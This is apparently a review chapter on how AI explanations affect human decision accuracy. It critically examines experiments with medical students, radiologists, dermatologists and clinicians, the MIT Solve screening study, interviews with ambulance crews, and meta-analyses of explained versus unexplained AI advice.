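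Expertise matters here in a different way than in Fok and Weld's account, where people need knowledge to check an AI's answer. Experts may be better at judging an explanation but have less use for it, because they can work out from the robot's behaviour what a novice has to read. The finding also comes from unusually simple explanations. The researchers wrote the robot's decision trees by hand, each with only four possible outcomes, so the display described the robot's reasoning exactly and was quick to read. If the robot had learned its behaviour, the explanation would probably have been longer or less accurate.

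## Experiments with doctors and medical students

Most participants in the earlier experiments had no training in the decisions they were making, so they had little knowledge to check an explanation against. Doctors know more, and according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) they are unlikely to adopt a language model's diagnosis in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. The results of two of the larger medical experiments seem to conflict on whether justifications help. In one, medical students who read the AI's reasons were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the other, radiologists who read step-by-step reasons made more correct diagnoses than any other group.

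### Explained prescriptions

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions each. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of which was right. GPT-4o chose the right drug 73 percent of the time, while the students had scored 62 percent on similar questions without help.

Students first divided 100 points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also read GPT-4o's reasons. For example, the explanation for a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack compared each of his blood fats with its target and gave his high risk as a reason to choose a statin first.

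Accuracy here means the share of points on the right drug, so a student who put 80 points on it scored 80 percent.

| | Advice alone | Advice with reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Because GPT-4o was right much more often than wrong, the reasons improved accuracy overall:

net effect = (0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) = +3.3 points

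If both effects stayed fixed, reasons would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 44 percent of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). But the effects would probably change with the AI's accuracy. Students who knew that an AI was right 95 percent of the time would follow most of its advice anyway, so the reasons would add less. Such an AI's few mistakes might also be more plausible. With an AI that was right only 45 percent of the time, students might learn to ignore both the advice and the reasons.

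The effect also depended on what the students thought before they saw the advice.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy, advice alone | Accuracy, advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When only the student or only the AI was right, the reasons changed accuracy by about 14 points in the AI's favour. They were as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Students gained on average because the AI was right more often than they were, and there is little sign that the reasons helped them tell good advice from bad.

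An average gain like this can hide harm because some patients benefit while others are harmed. If we treat points as decisions, the reasons would add about 46 right prescriptions per 1,000 and remove about 13. Total harm would still rise if each mistake they caused were more than 3.5 times as harmful as each one they prevented. The reasons also made students more certain when the AI was wrong, and a doctor who is more certain of a wrong prescription has less reason to ask a colleague about it. The students' certainty rose from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.2 means equal points for all five drugs and 1 means all the points on one.

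### A model of persuasion

Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model of how a reader should update, plus one distortion. If an AI is right 73 percent of the time and its errors fall equally on the four other drugs, its recommendation should multiply the odds of the recommended drug by 0.73 ÷ (0.27 ÷ 4), or about 10.8. An explanation adds a further factor:

new odds = old odds × 10.8 × e^(λq)

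Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly that impression sways the reader. The language model is assumed to write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, so the extra factor is the same on average for both. The formula resembles the anchoring formula of Rastogi and colleagues, in which people also give the AI's output too much weight.

Suppose a student gives 60 points to drug A, 20 to drug B and 20 to the rest, and the AI recommends B. If the student weights the recommendation correctly, B rises to 73 points and A falls to 20. If a fluent explanation then doubles the student's odds on B, B rises to 84 and A falls to 12. Compared with correct weighting, the student gains 11 points if B is right and loses 8 or 9 if A is right.

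To test the model, Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far the student moved. When the advice was right, the average was 84 percent without reasons and 88 percent with them. When it was wrong, the averages were 76 and 79 percent. In terms of odds, reasons multiplied the weight of right advice by roughly 1.4 and of wrong advice by roughly 1.2. These factors are similar enough to fit the model, but are indirect evidence that the explanations were equally convincing.

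Khanna and colleagues count any figure above 73 percent as overreliance, even when the advice was correct. That seems too harsh, since giving extra weight to correct advice is part of appropriate reliance. Students in both groups gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice, so they could to some extent tell the two apart.

### Adding probabilities

Half of the students in each group saw a single recommendation. The other half saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more cautious and so limit the harm from showing them reasons for wrong advice.

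| When the AI was wrong | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Instead, reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by only 3.1 when they saw a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a convincing argument removes the doubt that a probability raises. This may be right, but the evidence that the formats differ is weak. The losses differ by 3.5 points, and their published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.2, so chance could easily explain the gap.

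When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities with reasons still scored higher than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without reasons, so the probabilities themselves did not make students worse at handling wrong advice. One likely cause is that the probabilities came with a second drug, which must sometimes have been the right one. The two formats were therefore not equally informative in the experiment, although the model treats them as if they were.

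### Simulated policies

If reasons help in some cases and hurt in others, a system might show them selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their results to simulate two such policies but did not test either one with students.

| Policy | Share of cases with reasons | Gain per case with reasons | Gain over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give reasons | 100% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Only when the AI's confidence is above 85% | 52% | 4.4 points | about 2.3 points |
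| Only for the less competent half of students | 50% | 4.7 points | about 2.3 points |

They conclude that both selective policies are better than always giving reasons. But they compare the gain per case only for cases where reasons were given, which is about half of the cases under the selective policies. The last column shows each gain multiplied by the share of cases with reasons, and there always giving reasons has the largest gain.

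Selective explanation is better only if it withholds explanations in cases where they would do more harm than good. The AI's confidence was nearly useless for identifying these cases, because GPT-4o was right 74.4 percent of the time when it was confident and 73 percent overall. Sorting students by competence did not work either, because the more competent half also gained from explanations on average, though less. The simulation also leaves out how people would react to a missing explanation, which they might take as a warning.

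### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues tested their three formats on 101 American radiologists with an average of 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list and had no time limit. The AI was a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

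| What radiologists saw | Gain over no AI (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no justification | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, a short reason for each | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no justification, but each of these groups had only 23 or 24 people, so the interval is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasons helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it.

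However, the instruction to reason step by step also changed the advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with the instruction and 15 without it. That one extra correct answer could account for up to 4 or 5 of the 7.2 points, since radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90 percent of the time. Khanna and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same recommendations.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). In a second check, they analysed only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases the radiologists scored 94 percent with step-by-step reasons, 96 percent with lists, 90 percent with the barely justified diagnosis and 78 percent without AI, so step-by-step reasons no longer gave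 the best results.

The second check is less damaging than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 8 cases, and scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of them, so these cases cannot show whether reasons help radiologists catch mistakes. They do suggest that lists have some use, and that the list group may have done badly overall because GPT-4's first choice was so often wrong.

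The radiologists followed 30 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons and between 25 and 31 percent of those that came with little or no justification, so the reasons did not make mistakes noticeably easier to catch. The gain seems to have come mainly from better advice and from the radiologists following it more often when it was right.

Radiologists who saw lists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That is plausible, but the groups did not all face the same wrong diagnoses, and some may have been more tempting than others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementarity.

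### How far the two studies conflict

In both experiments, reasons raised average accuracy, largely because people followed right advice more closely. Reasons also made wrong advice more persuasive to the students, but not noticeably so to the radiologists. However, the radiologists judged only four or five wrong diagnoses, so their experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one on the students.

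There may also be a real difference in how easily the two groups could check the explanations. A radiologist who reads that a lesion has a bright rim can look for it on the scan, but a student who has forgotten how a drug works cannot check a claim about it from the question. The verifiability theory would then predict better results for radiologists, but the radiologists also had far more experience and saw the advice before giving any answer of their own.

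Other medical studies also found that wrong AI advice can mislead people. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, considered the correctness of the explanation and the diagnosis separately. Explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong, but a correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis misled people into agreeing with the diagnosis. For example, an AI might correctly point out fluid in a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

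Citations pose the same risk. Chanda and colleagues, who tested the dermatology system CORA, note that a cited source can cover the right disease and drug but lack the evidence that makes the answer correct.

### Differences between doctors

Much of the improvement in medical experiments comes from the advice itself. Of the 46 physicians in the CORA experiment, 37 became more accurate when they saw CORA's answers and citations, and one became less accurate. Adding an explanation to advice has a smaller and less consistent effect.

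*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, half showing melanomas and half benign moles. In the first round, the AI gave only its diagnosis. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists saw the same images again, and the AI also named the visual features behind its diagnosis and outlined them on the image. The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013).

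Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations may not have harmed the 20 who got worse, because some answers would probably have changed anyway, as with the pathologists' repeated estimates. One image was worth 6.25 points, so the average gain amounts to about one more correct image for every two dermatologists. Nobody saw the advice without explanations twice, so practice could also account for some of that gain.

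The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points per image when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Dermatologists therefore looked harder when they disagreed, whether or not they had an explanation.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found larger differences between individuals. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor in the United Kingdom estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when the AI also showed similar parts of images from its training data. The last improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The AI's own average error was 9.4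 days.

With explanations, individual results ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician went from agreeing with the AI on 49 percent of images to 98 percent and improved by 7.1 days. Another went from 97 to 69 percent and got worse by 4.4 days, commenting that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, so agreeing with it more often was likely to help.

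Nicolson and colleagues looked for ways to predict which clinicians would benefit from explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this, although with ten participants the study could have detected only a very strong pattern. Most of the clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful had improved, but a hospital cannot use that to decide in advance who should get them.

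### Deliberately faulty explanations

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients from their records, first alone, then with a dose recommended by an AI, and finally with the dose and a list of the factors that had raised or lowered it. Their average error, measured against doses set by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The error with explained advice was significantly lower than with no advice, but not significantly lower than with the unexplained dose.

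In another test on 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their effects so that the reasons no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the less experienced clinicians. So the content of the explanations affected the clinicians, who were not simply following the recommended dose.

It is less clear that the clinicians reacted badly. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation has reacted sensibly, but this lowers the score. Abandoning a good dose because of such an explanation would be a real loss, and the combined score does not distinguish this from a sensible drop in confidence.

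Doctors reviewed early versions of the normal explanations in He and colleagues' study, and the engineers added constraints so that, for example, rising blood sugar could not appear as a reason to lower the dose. The share of reasons that experts judged entirely correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 percent. An explanation that always agrees with medical knowledge is easier to accept, but it may be worse at exposing a faulty model. If the AI ever did lower a dose because blood sugar was rising, the constraint could hide the mistake from the clinician.

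### Who gains and who loses

The studies do not give a simple answer about expertise.

| Study | How it measured expertise | Who gained more from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Accuracy before advice | Weaker students, but not conclusively |
| He and colleagues | 1–3 years of practice against 4–6 | Juniors improved with the explained system, seniors hardly |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Under or over 12 years in radiology | Similar gains in both groups |
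| Chanda and colleagues (melanoma) | Years as a dermatologist | No relation |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Years in fetal ultrasound | No relation, among only ten people |

Khanna and colleagues grouped their students by competence and confidence. Weak but confident students gained 9.9 points on average from the AI's explanations. Strong but unsure students lost 0.7 points on average, because the explanations lowered their scores by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this second group "humble experts", although they were students who had scored above the median. Their average loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

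The results are least reliable for the top quarter of students. For them, reasons added 4.2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10.0 when it was wrong. The paper reports a net loss of 2.0 points, but with an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, these two figures give a net gain of about 0.4 points.

There is still a good reason to expect experts to benefit less. In the prescribing experiment, reasons were worth about 14 points to students when only the AI was right and cost them about 14 when only the student was right. The average effect is therefore roughly

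gain from reasons ≈ 14 × (AI accuracy − person's own accuracy)

With GPT-4o's accuracy of 73 percent, someone who is right half the time without help would gain about 3 percentage points, and someone who is right 90 percent of the time would lose about 2. The estimate assumes that experts are as easy to persuade as students, which may be too pessimistic. But it explains why competence relative to the AI should matter more than years of practice. GPT-4 was more accurate than the radiologists in every group, so even the experienced ones could gain from being persuaded. As models improve, more doctors will be able to gain in this way.

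Years of practice are also a poor measure of skill. In an earlier melanoma study by Chanda's group, the more often dermatologists used a skin microscope, the more they gained from explanations. The insulin-dose experiment had the opposite result. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray experiment in which explanations helped doctors from other specialties but not the experts. Novices and experts working with the Minecraft robot differed in much the same way.

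### From written cases to a ward

All of these experiments used written cases, stored images or old records, and some differed from practice in ways that affect the results. Half of the skin images showed melanomas, whereas most moles dermatologists see are clearly benign. An explanation that helps them recognise melanomas but makes them suspicious of harmless moles could look useful in the experiment and still lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. Sonographers normally measure a fetus to estimate its age, so estimating age by eye was unfamiliar to them.

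In a written case, the doctor and the AI also have mostly the same information. On a ward, the doctor can examine the patient and may know things that nobody has recorded. If an AI explains that it ruled out a blood clot partly because the patient has not travelled, a doctor who has just heard about a long flight can see at once why the advice is wrong. Explanations could therefore be more useful on a ward than these experiments suggest. A later test or a colleague may also catch a mistake that would count as final in an experiment.

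However, doctors on a ward are busy and see many recommendations a day, so they may not read the explanations. The insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, and clinicians there have to click a button to see its explanations. The experiment with eight clinicians showed them the explanations directly, so it doesn't show how often clinicians on the ward click the button.

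## Evidence from workplaces: a field experiment, interviews and surveys

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, received over 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges, more than its staff had time to read. Staff normally reject about half in a first screening, and outside judges assess the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* whether advice from GPT-4 would help with the first screening, and whether the advice should come with reasons.

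### The screening experiment

The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to a challenge on fair access to health care. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions, or about 63 per submission. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with GPT-4's advice alone, and with the advice plus a written rationale.

Screeners rejected a submission unless it was complete and intelligible, had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge, used technology, and was good enough to deserve an outside judge's time. Solve's staff consider the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

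GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, using examples from the previous year's decisions, and wrote a rationale of about 200 words. It advised passing a submission only if it put the chance of meeting each criterion at 75 percent or more, so it advised rejecting a submission with a 70 percent chance on one criterion. The researchers call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, and GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48.

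A timer on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes for each decision. If all five rationales ran to 200 words, reading them at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, not counting time spent on the application itself. Most screeners must have skimmed or read only the parts they wanted. Everyone had the same timer, so the experiment cannot show whether the rationales would have worked differently without time pressure.

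The 228 screeners were 20 Solve staff, 52 reviewers or others connected with Solve, 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit, and 43 people from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press report on the study, wrongly describes them all as experienced evaluators. Experts and non-experts responded to the advice in much the same way, so this mattered less than one might expect.

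### Advice to reject

The first column of the table shows how often screeners reached GPT-4's verdict without having seen it.

| | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4, all submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 advised rejecting on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| GPT-4 advised rejecting on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
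| Submissions that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Overall, seeing GPT-4's advice raised agreement with it by 19 percentage points, and including a rationale added only 2 more. Rationales raised agreement by almost 12 points (p = 0.006) when GPT-4 advised rejecting a submission on a judgement criterion, but made no detectable difference when it advised passing a submission or rejecting it on a factual criterion.

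The verifiability theory probably explains why rationales had the most influence where screeners were least able to check them. A screener can look in the application for a prototype and doesn't need an argument about it. But nothing in the application settles whether an idea deserves a judge's time, so a fluent argument is more likely to persuade the screener.

Solve normally has two people screen each submission independently, and they discuss it only if they disagree. Persuasive rationales would weaken this safeguard, because two screeners who have read the same rationale are no longer giving independent opinions. Suppose GPT-4 advises rejection on a judgement criterion and each screener rejects the submission at the rate in the table. Both would then reject it, with no discussion, about 6 percent of the time without AI, 19 percent with advice alone and 31 percent with rationales. The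 true figures would be somewhat higher, because both screeners would tend to reject the weaker submissions.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks for everyone except the staff. When the AI advised rejection on a judgement criterion without explaining why, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject the submission, compared with the pattern among people without AI. The researchers suggest that people who got no explanation went back to the application to find out what was wrong with it, while those given a rationale didn't need to. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, people who received explanations opened fewer of the documents.

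With factual criteria, by contrast, screeners who clicked more also overruled GPT-4 more often when its advice came with a rationale, again compared with people who had no AI. Closer study may have exposed faults in the rationales. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with a rejection may have clicked around to find support for passing the submission.

### Decision quality in successive versions

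No version of this study reports that rationales improved decisions, but the versions differ on whether rationales did harm. The early draft assesses quality only in a supplementary analysis of outside judges' ratings, in which screeners with unexplained advice chose better submissions than both those without AI and those with rationales. The researchers nevertheless put more weight on what AI could contribute. In a conference version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) concluded that AI could standardise decisions on objective criteria but that human oversight remained crucial for subjective ones.

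A year later, the same team (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) described an "oversight paradox" in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, in which explanations meant to strengthen people's judgement made them rely on the AI more. They reported that screeners who had AI advice, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who had none. Adding rationales brought no further improvement, and there were signs that it led screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

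In the latest version, the researchers restored the original title and reached their most negative conclusion so far. The new abstract appears on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, a page announcing a talk by Charles Ayoubi in November 2026. Advice without rationales improved decisions, as judged against an independent expert benchmark, but advice with rationales did not. Rationales substantially increased the number of good submissions that screeners rejected, and they reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

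The data do not seem to have changed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the latest version, gives the same agreement rates of 54 percent without AI and about 75 percent with it. The assessment of quality did change, but all three versions report that rationales were no better than advice alone, so that result deserves the most confidence. Whether explained advice is better than no AI is much less certain, because the 2025 version reported an improvement and the 2026 version reports none.

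The agreement rates allow a rough check on the latest conclusion. Rationales reduced the share of submissions that screeners passed from 62 to 57 percent, or about five more rejections per hundred decisions. Rationales would have made decisions worse overall than unexplained advice did only if experts would have passed more than half of those five submissions.

The 3,002 decisions cover only 48 submissions. GPT-4 advised rejecting 28 of them, and the agreement rates imply that about 17 of those rejections concerned judgement criteria. Only some of these 17 must have been wrong, and dozens of people judged each one. A different set of 48 submissions might have contained more or fewer tempting mistakes. The benchmark is also a matter of opinion, since according to Okoone it came from four experts, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

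The harm also depends on what happens after the decision. If a screener passes a weak submission, an outside judge spends some time reading it and can still reject it, but a strong submission that a screener rejects is lost. Without AI, screeners passed 68 percent of submissions, well above the half that Solve normally keeps. In interviews, staff said they gave submissions the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject them. GPT-4 made screeners stricter, which helps with the workload but makes them more likely to reject strong submissions, which is the more serious mistake. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for such rationales in fraud detection and compliance checks, where an organisation may want its staff to err on the side of caution.

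### What ambulance crews say they need

Ambulance crews work under time pressure while treating a patient, whereas a screener with two and a half minutes has nothing else to do. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States in June and July 2025. Twelve were basic emergency medical technicians, four were advanced technicians and nine were paramedics, including two chiefs from a large fire department. They had between 1 and 35 years' experience, though the basic technicians averaged only about two and a half. The researchers did not interview dispatchers or hospital staff, so the accounts of dispatch and handover come only from the ambulance side.

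Few of the clinicians used AI during calls. Nineteen mentioned using it for study or training, for example to invent practice cases, and six used it for work tasks such as writing reports or reading up on a topic. The researchers therefore asked the clinicians what they would want from AI and grouped the answers into 11 uses. They then assigned each use to stages of a call, based partly on the interviews and partly on their own expertise.

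| Stage | Difficulties that crews described | Help from AI that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch and drive to the scene | Vague or contradictory reports | Transcripts, a log of events, checks on the crew's work |
| Arrival and first contact | Possible danger, too much happening at once | Transcripts and a log, then reminders of the protocol |
| Assessment and treatment | Overload, tunnel vision, rarely used protocols | Protocol steps, doses, help with heart traces, possible diagnoses |
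| Drive to the hospital | Continuing treatment, poor radio connections | Much the same as during treatment |
| Handover | Details held in memory, hospital staff who may not listen | Transcripts, a log, a draft report |

At dispatch, the main problem is unreliable information. Nineteen of the 25 described messages becoming distorted on the way from the caller to the crew. In one system, anything from a hurt toe to an amputation is reported to the crew as a major injury. One technician had gone to calls for stomach pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An AI that reasons from the dispatch notes would repeat these errors, but its explanation could make them easier to spot. If it gives "abdominal pain" as the reason for its advice, a crew looking at an unconscious patient can dismiss the advice at once.

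At the hospital, the crew has to report how it found the patient, what it has done and what it thinks is wrong, often from memory. Here the crew itself has to explain a judgement, and it needs a reliable record to do so. One paramedic said that nurses and doctors sometimes don't take a crew's report seriously, and that a badly organised report can hide how ill the patient is.

Most of the 11 uses give a crew material to work with, such as transcripts, event logs, better photographs for diagnostic tools and draft reports, without recommending a medical decision. Even the help with diagnosis consists of possibilities to consider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* examined this kind of support for trauma teams, but laboratory experiments on explained advice mostly leave it out.

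None of the 11 uses is an explanation of the AI's advice. However, the researchers had asked crews to imagine an AI that was 100 percent accurate, so crews would have had no need to check its advice, and the omission does not show that they don't want explanations. When they discussed real AI, 19 of the 25 raised accuracy, one of the most common worries. One paramedic praised a medical search tool, OpenEvidence, because it links its answers to journal articles. Four clinicians thought that using AI in the field could take too long, especially if they had to verify its answers elsewhere.

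Nine clinicians asked who would be liable if AI advice harmed a patient. One pointed out that the person who followed the wrong protocol would still take the blame. A saved explanation could be useful even if nobody had time to read it during the call, because it would show what the crew knew when they followed or overruled the advice. But two clinicians worried that managers would use such records to second-guess decisions made under extreme pressure.

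### When an explanation is unwelcome

Experienced crews often recognise the kind of emergency and carry out the matching protocol without comparing options. Several said that under stress people fall back to the level of their training, so they rely on steps they have practised until they are automatic. An explanation that invites them to weigh the evidence interrupts this process in the middle of an emergency.

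They treat one another's reasons in the same way. One clinician said that when a partner suddenly changes course during a call, "You don't have to know why." The crew acts together and works out the reasons later. Some crews talk through every serious call afterwards, while others never do. Crews might welcome an AI's explanation more in that conversation than at the patient's side, and it could help less experienced clinicians learn from the case.

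However, the same clinician described a dispute that shows the limits of acting first. The clinician was with a critically ill patient in a remote area and wanted a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet arrived said not to send one. The two had no direct contact, so a third person relayed the clinician's findings. The clinician blamed the dispute partly on poor communication and partly on a lack of trust. AI advice has a similar weakness to the paramedic's, since it comes from outside the scene and depends on what someone has passed on. If the AI briefly stated what its advice was based on, the crew could see what it had missed.

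The format of an explanation matters as much as its timing. Of the 18 technologies that the clinicians mentioned, 16 require them to look at something, and most also require the use of a hand. A written rationale would therefore take their eyes off the patient. Hou and colleagues recommend spoken output with a visual backup, but a 50-word rationale takes about 20 seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, clinicians can't skim it, and it competes with the radio. Their example of a suitable explanation is much shorter: raised lactate, low blood pressure and fever, consistent with sepsis. A clinician can check most of that against the monitor and the patient in a few seconds.

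Hou and colleagues also propose that the AI adapt to the urgency of the call. It would only collect data during a cardiac arrest or major trauma, offer optional help on less urgent calls, and make active suggestions on routine ones. This fits the timed laboratory experiments, in which hurried people tended to rely more on advice that arrived with the case. However, the proposal is the researchers' design advice, and the clinicians did not ask for it. The researchers support it by saying that clinicians rarely imagined using AI during assessment and treatment on the scene, but their table of suggestions assigns 10 of the 11 uses to those stages. Few suggestions concern arrival and first contact.

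An AI that stayed completely silent on urgent calls would also withhold help when crews are most likely to develop tunnel vision. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers recommend alerts about overlooked details at such moments. The two proposals are compatible if crews can act on the alert without judging the AI's reasoning. For example, crews need no explanation for a spoken reminder that nobody has taken a blood pressure for ten minutes, but they do need one for advice to change the diagnosis.

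The interviews revealed problems that a laboratory task would probably miss, such as a radio that fails under a bridge or a nurse who does not listen. They cannot show how common these problems are, because a count of 4 out of 25 means only that four people raised a point, and others might have agreed if asked. The clinicians were also mostly talking about systems they had never used. In countries where doctors travel with ambulances, crews may have more freedom to depart from protocols and therefore more use for a system's reasons.

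### Preferences and actual use

People's stated preferences about explanations are weak evidence of what will improve their decisions, as with the preference for tables over graphs. A survey of clinicians could show which explanations they find clear or useful for planning treatment, but a clear explanation of wrong advice may do more harm than a confusing one.

People's choices can be misleading too. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders with the help of an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule advice that would have made the most money. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or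 left out the borrowers' demographics, which suggests they preferred not to know about the discrimination.

In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. People may therefore leave a useful explanation unopened because they do not see its value or because it might oblige them to do something costly. Explanations that hospital staff ignore are therefore not necessarily useless.

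Records from systems in daily use would show what staff do when no researcher is watching. At Zhongshan Hospital, a log of clicks would show how often clinicians open the insulin system's explanations, but not how those explanations affect their decisions. Busy clinicians probably open explanations mainly when they doubt the advice, much as Spillner and colleagues' participants read mainly when the AI disagreed with them.

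An invented example shows how badly such a log could mislead. Suppose a hospital's system issues 1,000 sepsis warnings. Staff doubt 100 of them and open the explanation each time. Without the explanations they would have dismissed 60 of these, but after reading them they dismiss only 40. They also dismiss 9 of the other 900 without opening anything. The log then shows staff dismissing 40 percent of the warnings whose explanations they read and 1 percent of the rest. The explanations prevented 20 dismissals, but a manager reading the log might conclude that they make staff more critical.

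Whether that was good for patients depends on how many of those 20 had sepsis. To find out, the hospital could show the explanation automatically for a random half of the warnings and check staff decisions in each half against the patients' later diagnoses.

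## What the pooled results show, and how far to trust them

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It also measures how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce.

Researchers can compare explained advice either with no AI or with the same advice unexplained. Only the second comparison shows what the explanation adds, because the first also includes the effect of the advice itself. Reviews sometimes mix these comparisons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found a benefit to diagnosis. One of its examples is a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent when an AI with explanations assisted neurosurgical diagnosis, which looks like a gain over having no AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*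 reports less favourable results. Of 13 studies of explanations and performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explained AI was worse than unexplained AI. Such counts also leave out the size of each effect and the number of participants.

### Haag's meta-analysis

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest synthesis devoted to explanations. It covers 27 articles reporting 33 studies, all of which measured how often people classified something correctly. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, because practice in one condition could affect performance in the next.

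| | Explained advice against no AI | Explained against unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Comparisons pooled | 38 | 68 |
| Average effect (95% interval) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Share of variation not due to chance | 86% | 50% |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. In most experiments of this kind, the standard deviation of people's accuracy is between 5 and 15 percentage points. If it is 10, people who get advice with explanations are about 5 points more accurate than people without AI, but only about 1 point more accurate than people who get advice alone, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

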